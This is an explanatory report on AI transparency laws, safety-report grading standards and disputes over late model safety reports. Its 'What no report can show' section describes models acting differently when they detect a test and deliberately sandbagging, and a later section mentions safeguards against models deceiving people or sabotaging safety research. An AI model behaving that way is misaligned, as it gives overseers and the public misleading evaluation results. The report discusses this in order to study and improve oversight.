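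The wording of California's AB 2013 makes thin summaries easy to defend. Lawmakers replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" after objections that included concerns about trade secrets, and later let developers give the number of data points as a range. The EU's template, by contrast, requires developers to name the main web domains they scraped. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot, Grok, trained on a particular drawing may get a data source and a collection period to investigate, but AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

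### xAI's suit against AB 2013

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and published a limited disclosure the next day. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that the state was taking its property without compensation, forcing it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and enforcing a law too vague to follow.

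On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found the complaint too abstract on trade secrets, because xAI had argued that differences between companies' datasets matter commercially but had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. He also rejected the vagueness claim for now, noting that xAI called the word "dataset" unclear but used it without difficulty throughout its complaint.

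The free speech claim came closest to succeeding. Courts apply the strictest test to most laws that force a company to make particular statements, requiring the state to show a compelling interest and use the narrowest means. Commercial speech gets an intermediate test, which requires a substantial interest and means no more extensive than necessary. A third, more lenient test, named after the *Zauderer* case, covers purely factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures, though PPC Land mistakenly calls it the stricter one.

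Bernal applied the intermediate test because AB 2013 gives people facts that help them choose between AI products. The judge found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, but not the likelihood required to suspend the law. The order therefore doesn't establish that AB 2013 is constitutional, a point Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* also makes.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. At the hearing on 18 November 2026 the judges appeared sceptical of its case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, which leaves Bernal's order as the latest ruling on AB 2013.

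xAI's best precedent is the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a case brought by another of Musk's companies. A California law, AB 587, made large social media companies report whether and how they defined six categories of content, such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that these reports would reveal a company's opinions on contentious political subjects and were not commercial speech. It applied the strictest test, which the law probably failed because the state could have informed consumers without demanding the definitions.

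AB 2013 is easier to defend because it requires companies to disclose facts about how they made their products. But the *X Corp.* court also held that a disclosure isn't commercial merely because it might influence customers, since otherwise a state could make a company publish its managers' political affiliations. xAI can use this against Bernal's emphasis on consumer choice. The state's best reply is that training data, unlike managers' politics, affects how well the product works.

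### How far the objections reach safety reports

The trade secret argument has little force against SB 53, which, unlike AB 2013, lets developers redact trade secrets. The vagueness argument is also weak, because each company chooses its own thresholds and procedures and would struggle to claim that it doesn't understand them. That argument might have slightly more force in New York, where a company must describe its framework "in detail" but the law doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

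The free speech argument is the main threat. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The article relies mostly on xAI's opponents, who think California will probably win. The Knight First Amendment Institute defends free speech, but its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* also supports the state on this claim and argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about products.

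A narrower ruling could still damage SB 53. On 9 November 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California climate laws, as National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) reports. The panel let the state require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, treating these reports as factual commercial speech. It found that requiring reports on climate-related financial risk was probably unconstitutional because it would force companies to make subjective, forward-looking judgments on a politically contested issue.

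A safety report contains both kinds of statement. The table compares what SB 53 requires with the closest ruling, although no court has yet applied these rulings to SB 53.

| What a large developer must publish | Nearest ruling | Risk of a successful challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages and intended uses | Facts about training data: allowed for now | Low |
| Results of tests on its own model | A company's own emissions: allowed | Fairly low |
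| Safety framework, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Definitions of hate speech: probably unconstitutional | Uncertain |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Climate risk reports: probably unconstitutional | Highest |

California could argue that a developer assesses its own product with its own tests, while climate risk depends on the whole economy. It could also argue that preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than informing investors. The court in the climate case suggested voluntary disclosure as a less restrictive alternative, but the legislature found in SB 53 that voluntary safety reporting had been inconsistent.

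The argument that companies could send their risk assessments to the state in confidence is harder to answer. California would have to show that publication itself makes people safer, for instance because outside experts find mistakes that officials miss. Incident reports and summaries of internal use are probably less open to challenge because they already go only to officials. Bernal, following a 2025 ruling on drug prices, distinguished between reporting to the government and speaking directly to the public.

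### The three disclosure fallacies

A law that survives in court can still accomplish little. Shen and colleagues argue that data transparency policy suffers from three fallacies: the specification gap, the enforcement gap and the impact gap. Rishi Bommasani, one of the paper's ten authors, also worked on the California Report and the EU's Transparency chapter, so the criticism comes partly from someone who favours disclosure.

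The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and the information it requires. Shen and colleagues match each goal with the least disclosure that would serve it. For example, a writer checking for copyright infringement needs a way to ask whether a particular book was in the training data, which AB 2013 does not provide. The first disclosures support this criticism, although a list of sources can still give a journalist or a lawyer somewhere to start.

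SB 53 is meant to let outsiders check companies' claims about catastrophic risk, but a company can comply by publishing only a brief summary of the results. Redaction can make the claims even harder to check, because the details of a weapons test that specialists most want to see are often the most dangerous to publish. SB 53 still has a clearer purpose than AB 2013, whose supporters hoped it would help with bias, privacy, copyright and false answers.

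The enforcement gap is about whether anyone makes companies publish and checks that what they publish is true. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosure with American food labels, an often-cited model for it. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but it later stopped random checks. Between 1998 and 2008, the agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

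AB 2013 has no enforcement clause and names no agency to enforce it. The state would probably have to use its general unfair competition law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books may invite a far more expensive lawsuit, so it has a strong reason to be vague. This is the most convincing of the three criticisms of AB 2013, although the total penalty would depend on how a court counted violations.

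Omissions are easier to detect and punish in large developers' safety reports than in the training data disclosures required by AB 2013. SB 53, unlike AB 2013, has its own enforcer, penalties and whistleblower protections. Outsiders can also rerun some safety tests on a released model, while nobody can tell by questioning a model whether its developer licensed the data. But outsiders usually can't repeat tests on versions without safeguards, and those tests are often the most important. SB 53's penalties don't cover smaller frontier developers, so there is almost no check on what they leave out.

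The impact gap arises when accurate disclosures change nobody's behaviour. Readers may not understand them, and customers may have no alternative if every good model was trained on the same sort of data. Companies may also respond in unhelpful ways. After a US law required sesame on allergy labels, some food makers added sesame to their products and declared it, which was easier than keeping it out. The impact gap is the least tested of the three claims, because Shen and colleagues wrote just as AB 2013 took effect and had to rely mainly on evidence from food, home loans and privacy notices.

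Consumer pressure is probably even weaker for catastrophic risk. Most victims of a biological attack would not be customers of the company whose model helped cause it, and a customer who is happy with a model has little personal reason to leave. Developers could also imitate the food makers by declaring every new model potentially dangerous. This is prudent if they also strengthen the safeguards, but it doesn't help readers tell which models are most dangerous.

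But safety reports can influence companies in other ways. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for intermediaries, such as researchers and journalists, who can explain them to everyone else. Safety reports already have many such readers. SB 53 also makes a large developer's published framework binding, so publishing it changes what the company must do even if no customer reads it.

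## Judging whether a published report says enough

Most readers of a safety report can't repeat the developer's tests, so they have to judge the report itself. Researchers have published several tools for this. All of them measure what a company discloses, so a company with a dangerous model can still score well.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest tool is the index of 100 yes-or-no indicators that Wan and colleagues published in December 2025. Of the indicators, 34 concern the data, computing and labour that went into a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. Two members of the team scored 13 companies on every indicator and agreed in 89% of the 1,300 cases. The team then sent each company its scores, and many companies clarified or added to their disclosures. This raised the average score by almost 10 points, so a score partly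 reflects how much effort a company puts into responding to the graders.

Most of the indicators are of little use in judging a safety report. A company gets as many points for publishing its organisation chart as for publishing its risk test results. Ten indicators deal with risks and safeguards, and the last column below counts only their points.

| Company | Score in 2025, of 100 | Change since 2024 | Risks and safeguards, of 10 |
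|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | 9 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Slight fall | 6 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | 7 |
| Google | 41 | −6 | 3 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | 2 |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | 1 |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | New | 0 |

OpenAI came seventh overall but tied with Anthropic for second place on risks and safeguards. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, came second overall but earned only four of the ten points for risks and safeguards. Twelve of the 13 companies reported what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests.

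### Why the average score fell

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. About half of that fall came from adding four companies that averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49. Roughly another 3 points were lost because the companies that Wan and colleagues scored only in 2024 had done better than average. The average for the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 fell by about 6 points.

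Even those 6 points are hard to interpret, because the indicators changed. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team rewrote, split or merged earlier ones to make the other 36. Some became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point by clearly describing several of its model's capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for after the main training run. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the 2025 edition was the first to update the original indicators.

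Some companies did become more secretive. OpenAI named its cloud provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and stopped listing the kinds of harmful behaviour it restricts, which helps to explain its fall of 29 points. It is less clear that greater secrecy explains Mistral's fall of 37 points. Its flagship model was open-weight in 2024 and closed in 2025. Mistral also wrote its own submission in 2024, but the index team had to compile one from public sources in 2025. Submissions the team compiled scored about half as much as those companies wrote.

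No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by 13 October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still said the index was in its third edition. The scores therefore describe flagship models that companies chose in May 2025, before the EU's duties began. The next edition should test those duties better, because Wan and colleagues matched their questions on training data to the EU's template and expect the law to raise the scores. Meanwhile, a buyer who wants to compare a model's documents with the EU's requirements could look at *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector that grades documentation against a matrix drawn from the Code of Practice.

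### The STREAM standard, criterion by criterion

The index shows whether a company published any risk results, but a reader also needs to know whether those results are meaningful. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reporting a test of a model's chemical or biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and the leading AI companies. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for supplying all or most of the further detail.

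Some criteria are alternatives, so no more than 23 apply to one test. A multiple-choice test, for instance, needs no graders.

| Subject | Minimum, for half a point | Further detail, for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and threat | What the test measures, and which attackers and weapons it concerns | Why the test suits that purpose, and its main limits |
| Meaning of the score | Whether the score is strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability | Which scores would count, why, and whether the developer chose them before testing |
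| Example question | One question and answer, with dangerous details removed | Whether the example is typical |
| Number of questions | How many the model answered | If it answered only some, how many exist and how the developer chose |
| Format and scoring | The kind of answer required | Unusual scoring, and changes to the designer's method |
| Answer key | Who wrote it, and their qualifications | How anyone checked it |
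| Human graders, if any | Their qualifications and employers | How many there were, and how the developer found them |
| How they graded | Their instructions, and whether they knew which answers came from the model | How many graded each answer, and how they settled differences |
| Their agreement | Whether they mostly agreed | A statistic |
| AI grader, if any | Which model it was | Any changes made to it |
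| How it graded | Its instructions | A sample prompt, and how many times it graded each answer |
| Check on its grades | Whether anyone compared them with other grades | A statistic, or the reason for not checking |
| Model version | Which version took the test, and with which safeguards | How its abilities differ from those of the released model |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on, and whether testers tried to get round them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't |
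| Testing methods | Prompts, tools and number of attempts | Full detail, including limits on time and length |
| Score | The average, the maximum or another suitable figure | Exact figures, and the reason for choosing them |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error | How many times the developer ran the test |
| Other conditions | Results with different tools or safeguards, or a statement that there are none | Exact figures, or the reason for not trying |
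| People tested, if any | How many, and their qualifications | How the developer recruited them |
| Their scores | The average or a similar figure | A margin of error, and any differences from the model's test |
| Their conditions | Time allowed and resources | What motivated them, and how long a question usually took |
| If no people, why not | A reason | Supporting detail, such as the cost |
| If no people, another yardstick | Scores of other models, or experts' opinions | Why the comparison is valid, and its weaknesses |
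| Conclusion | How risky the model is, and what the developer did about it | How much each piece of evidence counted |
| What would have changed it | Results that would have led to another conclusion | Whether the developer registered them beforehand |
| Forecast | How performance may improve in the next few months | The reason, and when a later model may reach a threshold |
| Time to decide | Roughly how long staff had to consider the results before release | A figure |
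| Disagreements | Whether there were any serious ones | What they were about, and how the company handled them |

The criteria on safeguards and testing methods matter most when a score is low. If the model refused to answer or the testers used a poor prompt, an attacker who bypasses the safeguards or writes a better prompt would get better results than the testers did.

A developer can leave out dangerous details without losing points if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them in the report. Other information has to be in the report itself, so a developer that uses a well-known test must include human experts' scores on it, even if the test's designers have already published them.

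McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every applicable criterion. They wrote the standard for tests with fixed questions, so it doesn't fully cover red-teaming or "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Much of it would still apply to those methods and to other dangers, such as cyberattacks.

### How three leading reports did

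In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports from the spring of 2025. These were OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the last of which had caused a dispute by being published late. All three graders had helped to write the standard. They settled disagreements by discussion or, in a few cases, by vote, and let the companies comment before finishing.

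For 16 of the 23 criteria counted, at least one test in the three reports met the minimum, and for eight of those, at least one test earned full credit. No single test came close to meeting the minimum on 16 criteria. OpenAI met at least the minimum on 11 of 20 criteria for one o3 test but on only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best test did so on 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best on 5 of 19.

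Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind gave margins of error on a virology test, but it left out the scores of human experts, which OpenAI and Anthropic gave. OpenAI also explained clearly how it had made a different test harder by removing the multiple-choice answers. None of the three printed an example question, described its testing methods in full or stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion.

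Two of the omissions could have misled readers. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test.

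OpenAI's report probably missed a real improvement from o1 to its successor, o3, because OpenAI used an easier version of the virology test. In that version, the model picks one correct answer, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

These three reports are not a fair sample of the industry. Reed and colleagues considered only companies that had promised to test for these dangers and had published enough about their tests to grade. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or almost nothing about such tests, and would have scored much lower. The results show roughly the best practice of spring 2025, before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports are becoming more detailed.

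### A bare claim, graded and rewritten

Suppose a developer publishes this: "We gave the model 200 multiple-choice questions on virology. It scored 48%, below the level of human experts, and did not reach our threshold for biological risk, so we released it with our standard safeguards."

Twenty criteria apply because the test needs no graders and the developer compares the model with people. The claim scores 3 out of 20. The last column of the table contains a rewritten version, with invented details, that scores 20.

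| Subject | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and threat | 0 | The test measures whether the model can explain why virus experiments fail. A small group with undergraduate training would need such help to make a known virus as a weapon, and virologists told us that failed experiments stop most beginners. The test does not measure manual skill. |
| Meaning of the score | 0 | Before testing, we decided that a 95% confidence interval wholly below the experts' average of 61% would be strong evidence against expert ability, because real laboratory work is harder than multiple choice. |
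| Example question | 0 | "Cells infected with (virus removed) show no change after (step removed). Which of these five mistakes is the likeliest cause?" The model chose (answer removed), which was wrong. The question is of average difficulty. |
| Number of questions | 1 | The model answered all 200 questions in the test. |
| Format and scoring | 1 | Each question had five options and one correct answer, and all questions counted equally. |
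| Answer key | 0 | Two virologists at an outside laboratory wrote the key. Two others checked it and removed six questions on which they disagreed, leaving 200. |
| Model version | 0 | We tested the released model with its safeguards off. This did not change its score on general science questions. |
| Safeguards | 0 | No safeguards were on, so we had none to get round. The model refused no questions. |
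| Testing methods | 0 | We tried 12 prompts on 20 practice questions and used the best, which is in the appendix. The model could write up to 16,000 tokens per answer, at temperature 1, and had one attempt at each question in a run. It had no tools or extra training. |
| Score | 0.5 | The model averaged 48%, and its best run reached 52%. We give the average because it shows what a user would normally get. |
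| Uncertainty | 0 | The 95% confidence interval is 41% to 55%, from ten runs. |
| Other conditions | 0 | With web search, the model averaged 53% (46% to 60%). |
| People tested | 0 | Twenty virologists with doctorates took the test. We recruited them through two professional societies, and 15 of them work in the United States. |
| Their scores | 0 | They averaged 61% (55% to 67%) on the same 200 questions. We use averages for both so that readers can compare them. |
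| Their conditions | 0 | They had 16 hours over two days and could search the web but not use AI. We paid a bonus for scores above 60%. A question usually took four minutes. |
| Conclusion | 0.5 | The model is below expert level at this task, so we released it with our standard safeguards. This test was our main evidence, and a week of red-teaming by outside biologists supported it. |
| What would have changed it | 0 | If either interval had reached 61%, we would have added stricter safeguards. We gave this rule to a government tester before we began. |
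| Forecast | 0 | Our last two models each gained about 5 points within six months as users found better prompts. A similar gain would take this model past our limit. We expect our next model, due in spring, to start above it. |
| Time to decide | 0 | Our safety team had 12 working days between the last test and the release. |
| Disagreements | 0 | One of six reviewers thought the result with web search was too close to the limit. We told the chief executive, who approved the release on condition that we repeat the test every month. |

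The original earns its points for the number and format of the questions, and half points for a score and a conclusion that it doesn't explain. It mentions human experts and a threshold but gives neither the experts' score nor the threshold's value.

The new version gets full marks, but its conclusion could still be wrong. The virologists could search the web, so the fairest comparison is with the model's score of 53% when it could search too, and the margins of error on those two scores overlap. A critic could reasonably argue from this that the developer should have added stricter safeguards. The original left out all of these numbers, so nobody could have used it to make that argument.

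### Grading the framework behind the report

When a safety report puts a model below a threshold, the threshold usually comes from the company's safety framework, so a vague threshold in the framework makes the report's conclusion vague too. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks and published quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

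Companies could write much better frameworks without any new ideas, since one that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between the median score and the best available is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median there is 20% and the best available is 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

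Stelling and colleagues scored every company they assessed below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. Companies often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. When a report claims that a model's risk is acceptable, it helps to check the company's framework for a definition, though there often isn't one.

Stelling and colleagues' percentages measure only whether a company had written a commitment down, not how well it carries the commitment out. They took most of their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, following a scheme that one of them, Siméon Campos, helped devise. A company that prefers another approach to risk would score badly no matter how careful it was. But other graders have also given low marks. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 gave no company better than a C+ overall, according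 to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

### Counting the changes that companies don't announce

Frameworks also change between releases, so a grade for one version soon goes out of date. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every version that could still be found and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covers, its threshold, who must act, how firmly the company is bound, what it will disclose or what follows from a bad result. Zhu then read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, to see whether a reader would learn of the change from it.

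The share of silent changes depends on how to treat vague announcements:

strict rate = (unmentioned changes + vaguely mentioned changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = unmentioned changes ÷ all material changes

Where companies gave an account, they clearly announced about 36 of every 100 material changes, mentioned 34 vaguely and left out 30. The strict rate, which counts vague mentions as omissions, is therefore 64%, and the lenient rate, which does not, is 30%.

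Three quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. By the strict measure, 70% of the weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. The difference could be due to concealment, but changelog writers may also describe the improvements they worked on and forget the deletions.

Companies that listed more individual changes left fewer unmentioned. The best way to report changes is a redline, a copy of the document that marks every edit. Anthropic has published one with each revision of its main framework since version 2.2. xAI gave no account of its four revisions. In nine cases, companies replaced a file with an edited one but kept the same web address or version number.

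Zhu's figures are less certain than they look. One of Anthropic's Claude AI models did the first round of coding, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually, but nobody else coded the entries independently. The wide gap between the two rates also shows how much they depend on what counts as an announcement.

SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework, but the justification need not list every commitment that changed. Zhu argues that the law should require such a list. Until it does, anyone who may later need to check a release should save a copy of the developer's framework on the day the model comes out.

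### Whether the scores reward paperwork

It is partly true that all these scores reward companies for writing well. IBM earned its 95 for Granite 3.3, part of a family of models. IBM says the family's 8-billion-parameter model cost about $10 million to build. Such a small model is much less likely to help anyone cause a catastrophe than the flagships of OpenAI or xAI, so the ranking doesn't measure whose model is most dangerous.

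STREAM has a similar weakness. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed. They also grade each reported test separately, so a developer that ran one easy test and described it perfectly would look better than one that ran six demanding tests and described them in a hurry. Safety teams often work to tight commercial deadlines, and writing the report may leave them less time for testing.

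Nobody outside a company can check a test the company doesn't report, however good the test was. Reed and colleagues could explain o3's misleading virology score only because OpenAI had disclosed which version of the test it used. Without that detail, readers would have gone on believing that o3 was no better than o1.

Research on ordinary benchmarks also suggests that readers shouldn't take a score on trust. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Different settings may explain many of these differences, in which case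 readers can learn little from a score published without its settings.

The objection therefore holds for totals and rankings but not for individual items. A reader learns little from knowing that one company scored 46 and another 35. It is much more useful to know that a report omits the experts' score or the state of the safeguards, because the reader can ask the developer for that information and treat the conclusion as unsupported until the developer provides it. McCaslin and colleagues tried to make such information easy to provide. They found that a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria, and they supply a three-page template.

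### What no report can show

Even a perfect report only describes how a model behaved while its developer was testing it. If a prompt looks like a test, the model may behave better than it would with a real user, or may deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Stelling and colleagues give this as one reason AI companies can't simply copy the safety methods of older industries.

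A developer can report how often its model's outputs mentioned being tested, and try to make the tests look like ordinary use. But a model may detect signs of a test without mentioning them, and none of STREAM's 28 criteria addresses this. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen deliberately manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. An AI model could produce misleading test results without anyone at the company intending it, and the company would then publish an inaccurate report in good faith.

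A report also cannot establish the most that a model can do, because users keep finding better prompts and tools after release. A test result is therefore only a minimum. STREAM requires developers to forecast how far users will exceed that minimum, but the forecast can be badly wrong. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which outsiders can keep improving.

A reader also can't tell from a report which tests the developer ran but left out. If the developer gave an outside body a list of its planned tests before starting, that body can notice if one is missing from the report. Otherwise, readers depend on whistleblowers and investigators.

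## What has happened when reports were late, missing or disputed

Until August 2025, no law in Europe or the United States required developers to publish safety information when they released a model, so the disputes of that spring and summer were about developers' voluntary promises. The best documented dispute concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened the model to the public for free on 25 March 2025 and published nothing about its safety testing. It advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which made it hard to argue that promises about frontier AI did not apply. Nolan and Kahn (2025) concluded in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the White House commitments almost certainly covered the model.

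Most of the dates below come from PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by an activist group that wanted Google held to account. These dates match Fortune's reporting at the time.

| Date in 2025 | Days after public access | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Anyone can use the model; Google publishes no safety report |
| 2 April | 8 | Google tells Fortune that a report is "forthcoming" |
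| 3 April | 9 | Google's head of product for Gemini explains that the model has no card because the release is "experimental" |
| 9 April | 15 | Google leaves Fortune's questions about UK government testing unanswered |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a six-page model card |
| 28 April | 34 | Google adds a mention of "third party external testers" to the card but doesn't name them |
| Late June | About 90 | Google publishes a longer report |
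| 29 August | 157 | Google confirms that the UK's AI Security Institute has tested the model |

Google's first defence, that the model was experimental, is weak. Anyone could use the model, and PauseAI points out that the "preview" version Google documented on 16 April was essentially the same.

Google's second defence was that it had broken no promise. In April a spokesperson called the accusation "inaccurate" and said that a fuller safety report would come "once per model family", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. This is a better argument, because neither the White House nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for a report on a model. But Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, warned that one report per family might leave out versions that Google later tunes for coding or cybersecurity.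 Such versions can behave very differently from the original.

Bankston said the card might be thin because Google had not finished its safety tests, or because it had finished them and decided to hold back the results until the model was available to all its users. The first possibility would be much more serious, because the Seoul signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google said it had tested the model before release, but readers of the card had no way to check.

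In August, 60 UK lawmakers called Google's conduct "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter published by PauseAI. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the UK institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

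Google did not say in its statement when the institute tested the model. If officials got access only after 25 March, their findings could not have influenced the decision to release it.

PauseAI accused Google of violating the spirit of its promise to assess risks before release, and of explicitly violating its promise to explain how outsiders take part. The second charge is stronger, because Google could have kept that promise even by saying that no outsiders were involved. Instead, its first card didn't mention outside testing, and the company took five months to name a government tester.

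SB 53 would require Google to publish a transparency report on the first day of a launch like this one, whatever Google called the release. The report would have to summarize the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law would apply only if Google had used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, and Google has not disclosed how many it used.

Under the EU's Code, which Google has signed, Google would have to give the AI Office a full Model Report on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepted a delay. Had this rule applied to the 2025 Gemini release, that extension would have ended on 15 April, the day before Google published its six-page document. But the Model Report is confidential, and the Code requires a public summary only as far as necessary. A British lawmaker or journalist asking about Gemini would therefore have a firmer basis for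 expecting public information under California's law than under the EU's.

### Deep Research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI had also published late that year, before Google did. It launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025 and dated the tool's system card 25 February, so paying subscribers used it for 23 days without one. Nolan and Kahn cite the delay as part of a wider pattern and report no explanation from OpenAI.

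Deep Research may also fall outside California's SB 53. OpenAI built it on a version of o3, which is not among the three models that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 operations. If that estimate is right, SB 53 would not require a report on Deep Research today. The EU's lower threshold would probably cover it. If a model gained a tool such as web search, a signatory to the EU's code of practice would have to reconsider its case for releasing the model, and update the Model Report if that case no longer held.

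OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it released on 14 April 2025. It explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. This explanation fits the wording of the White House commitments, which cover only a company's or the industry's most advanced models.

It is less convincing as an argument about safety. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model. Safety tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, which OpenAI judged too low to prevent its release. Kahn and Nolan point out that, without a report, nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1's risks were high enough to prevent release. Readers also couldn't compare it with o3 until two days later, when OpenAI released o3 and its safety report.

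Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code exempts a model just because it is less capable than its developer's best one. SB 53's threshold is based only on computing operations, so a model above it needs a report even if a newer model outperforms it. The Code comes closer to OpenAI's view, because it lets a developer skip outside testing and the public summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. OpenAI could have argued to the AI Office that its model met this standard, but only in a Model Report and with evidence for each risk.

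xAI took the longest of those that eventually published. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and dated the model card 20 August, 42 days later. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, so it had promised a public account of its risk assessments without a specific promise to publish a report on each model.

The table applies today's rules to dates in 2025. The California column assumes that each model took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the EU column assumes that each one poses systemic risk.

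| Release | Public access | First safety report | Gap | Due under SB 53 | Due to the AI Office under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days | 2 February, if OpenAI had substantially modified the model | A Model Report, or an update to an existing one |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days | 25 March | 25 March, or 15 April with an accepted delay |
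| GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | No report | 14 April | 14 April, or 7 May with an accepted delay |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days | 9 July | 9 July, or 30 July with an accepted delay |

A deadline doesn't help when a report arrives on time but contains little. Meta's card for Llama 4, released the same spring, was about as short as Google's, and safety researchers criticised it for the same reason. SB 53 would have required Meta to include summaries of its risk assessments, but it sets no minimum length for them.

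### GPT-5.3-Codex, the first accusation under SB 53

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex with a system card in early February 2026. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow.

The dispute is about a condition in that framework that calls for special safeguards when a model reaches the "high" level of risk for cybersecurity. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced that this was the company's first model to reach that level. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that The Midas Project argued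 OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards.

OpenAI replied that a model needs those safeguards only if it has high cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify the meaning. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy and so didn't need the safeguards, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

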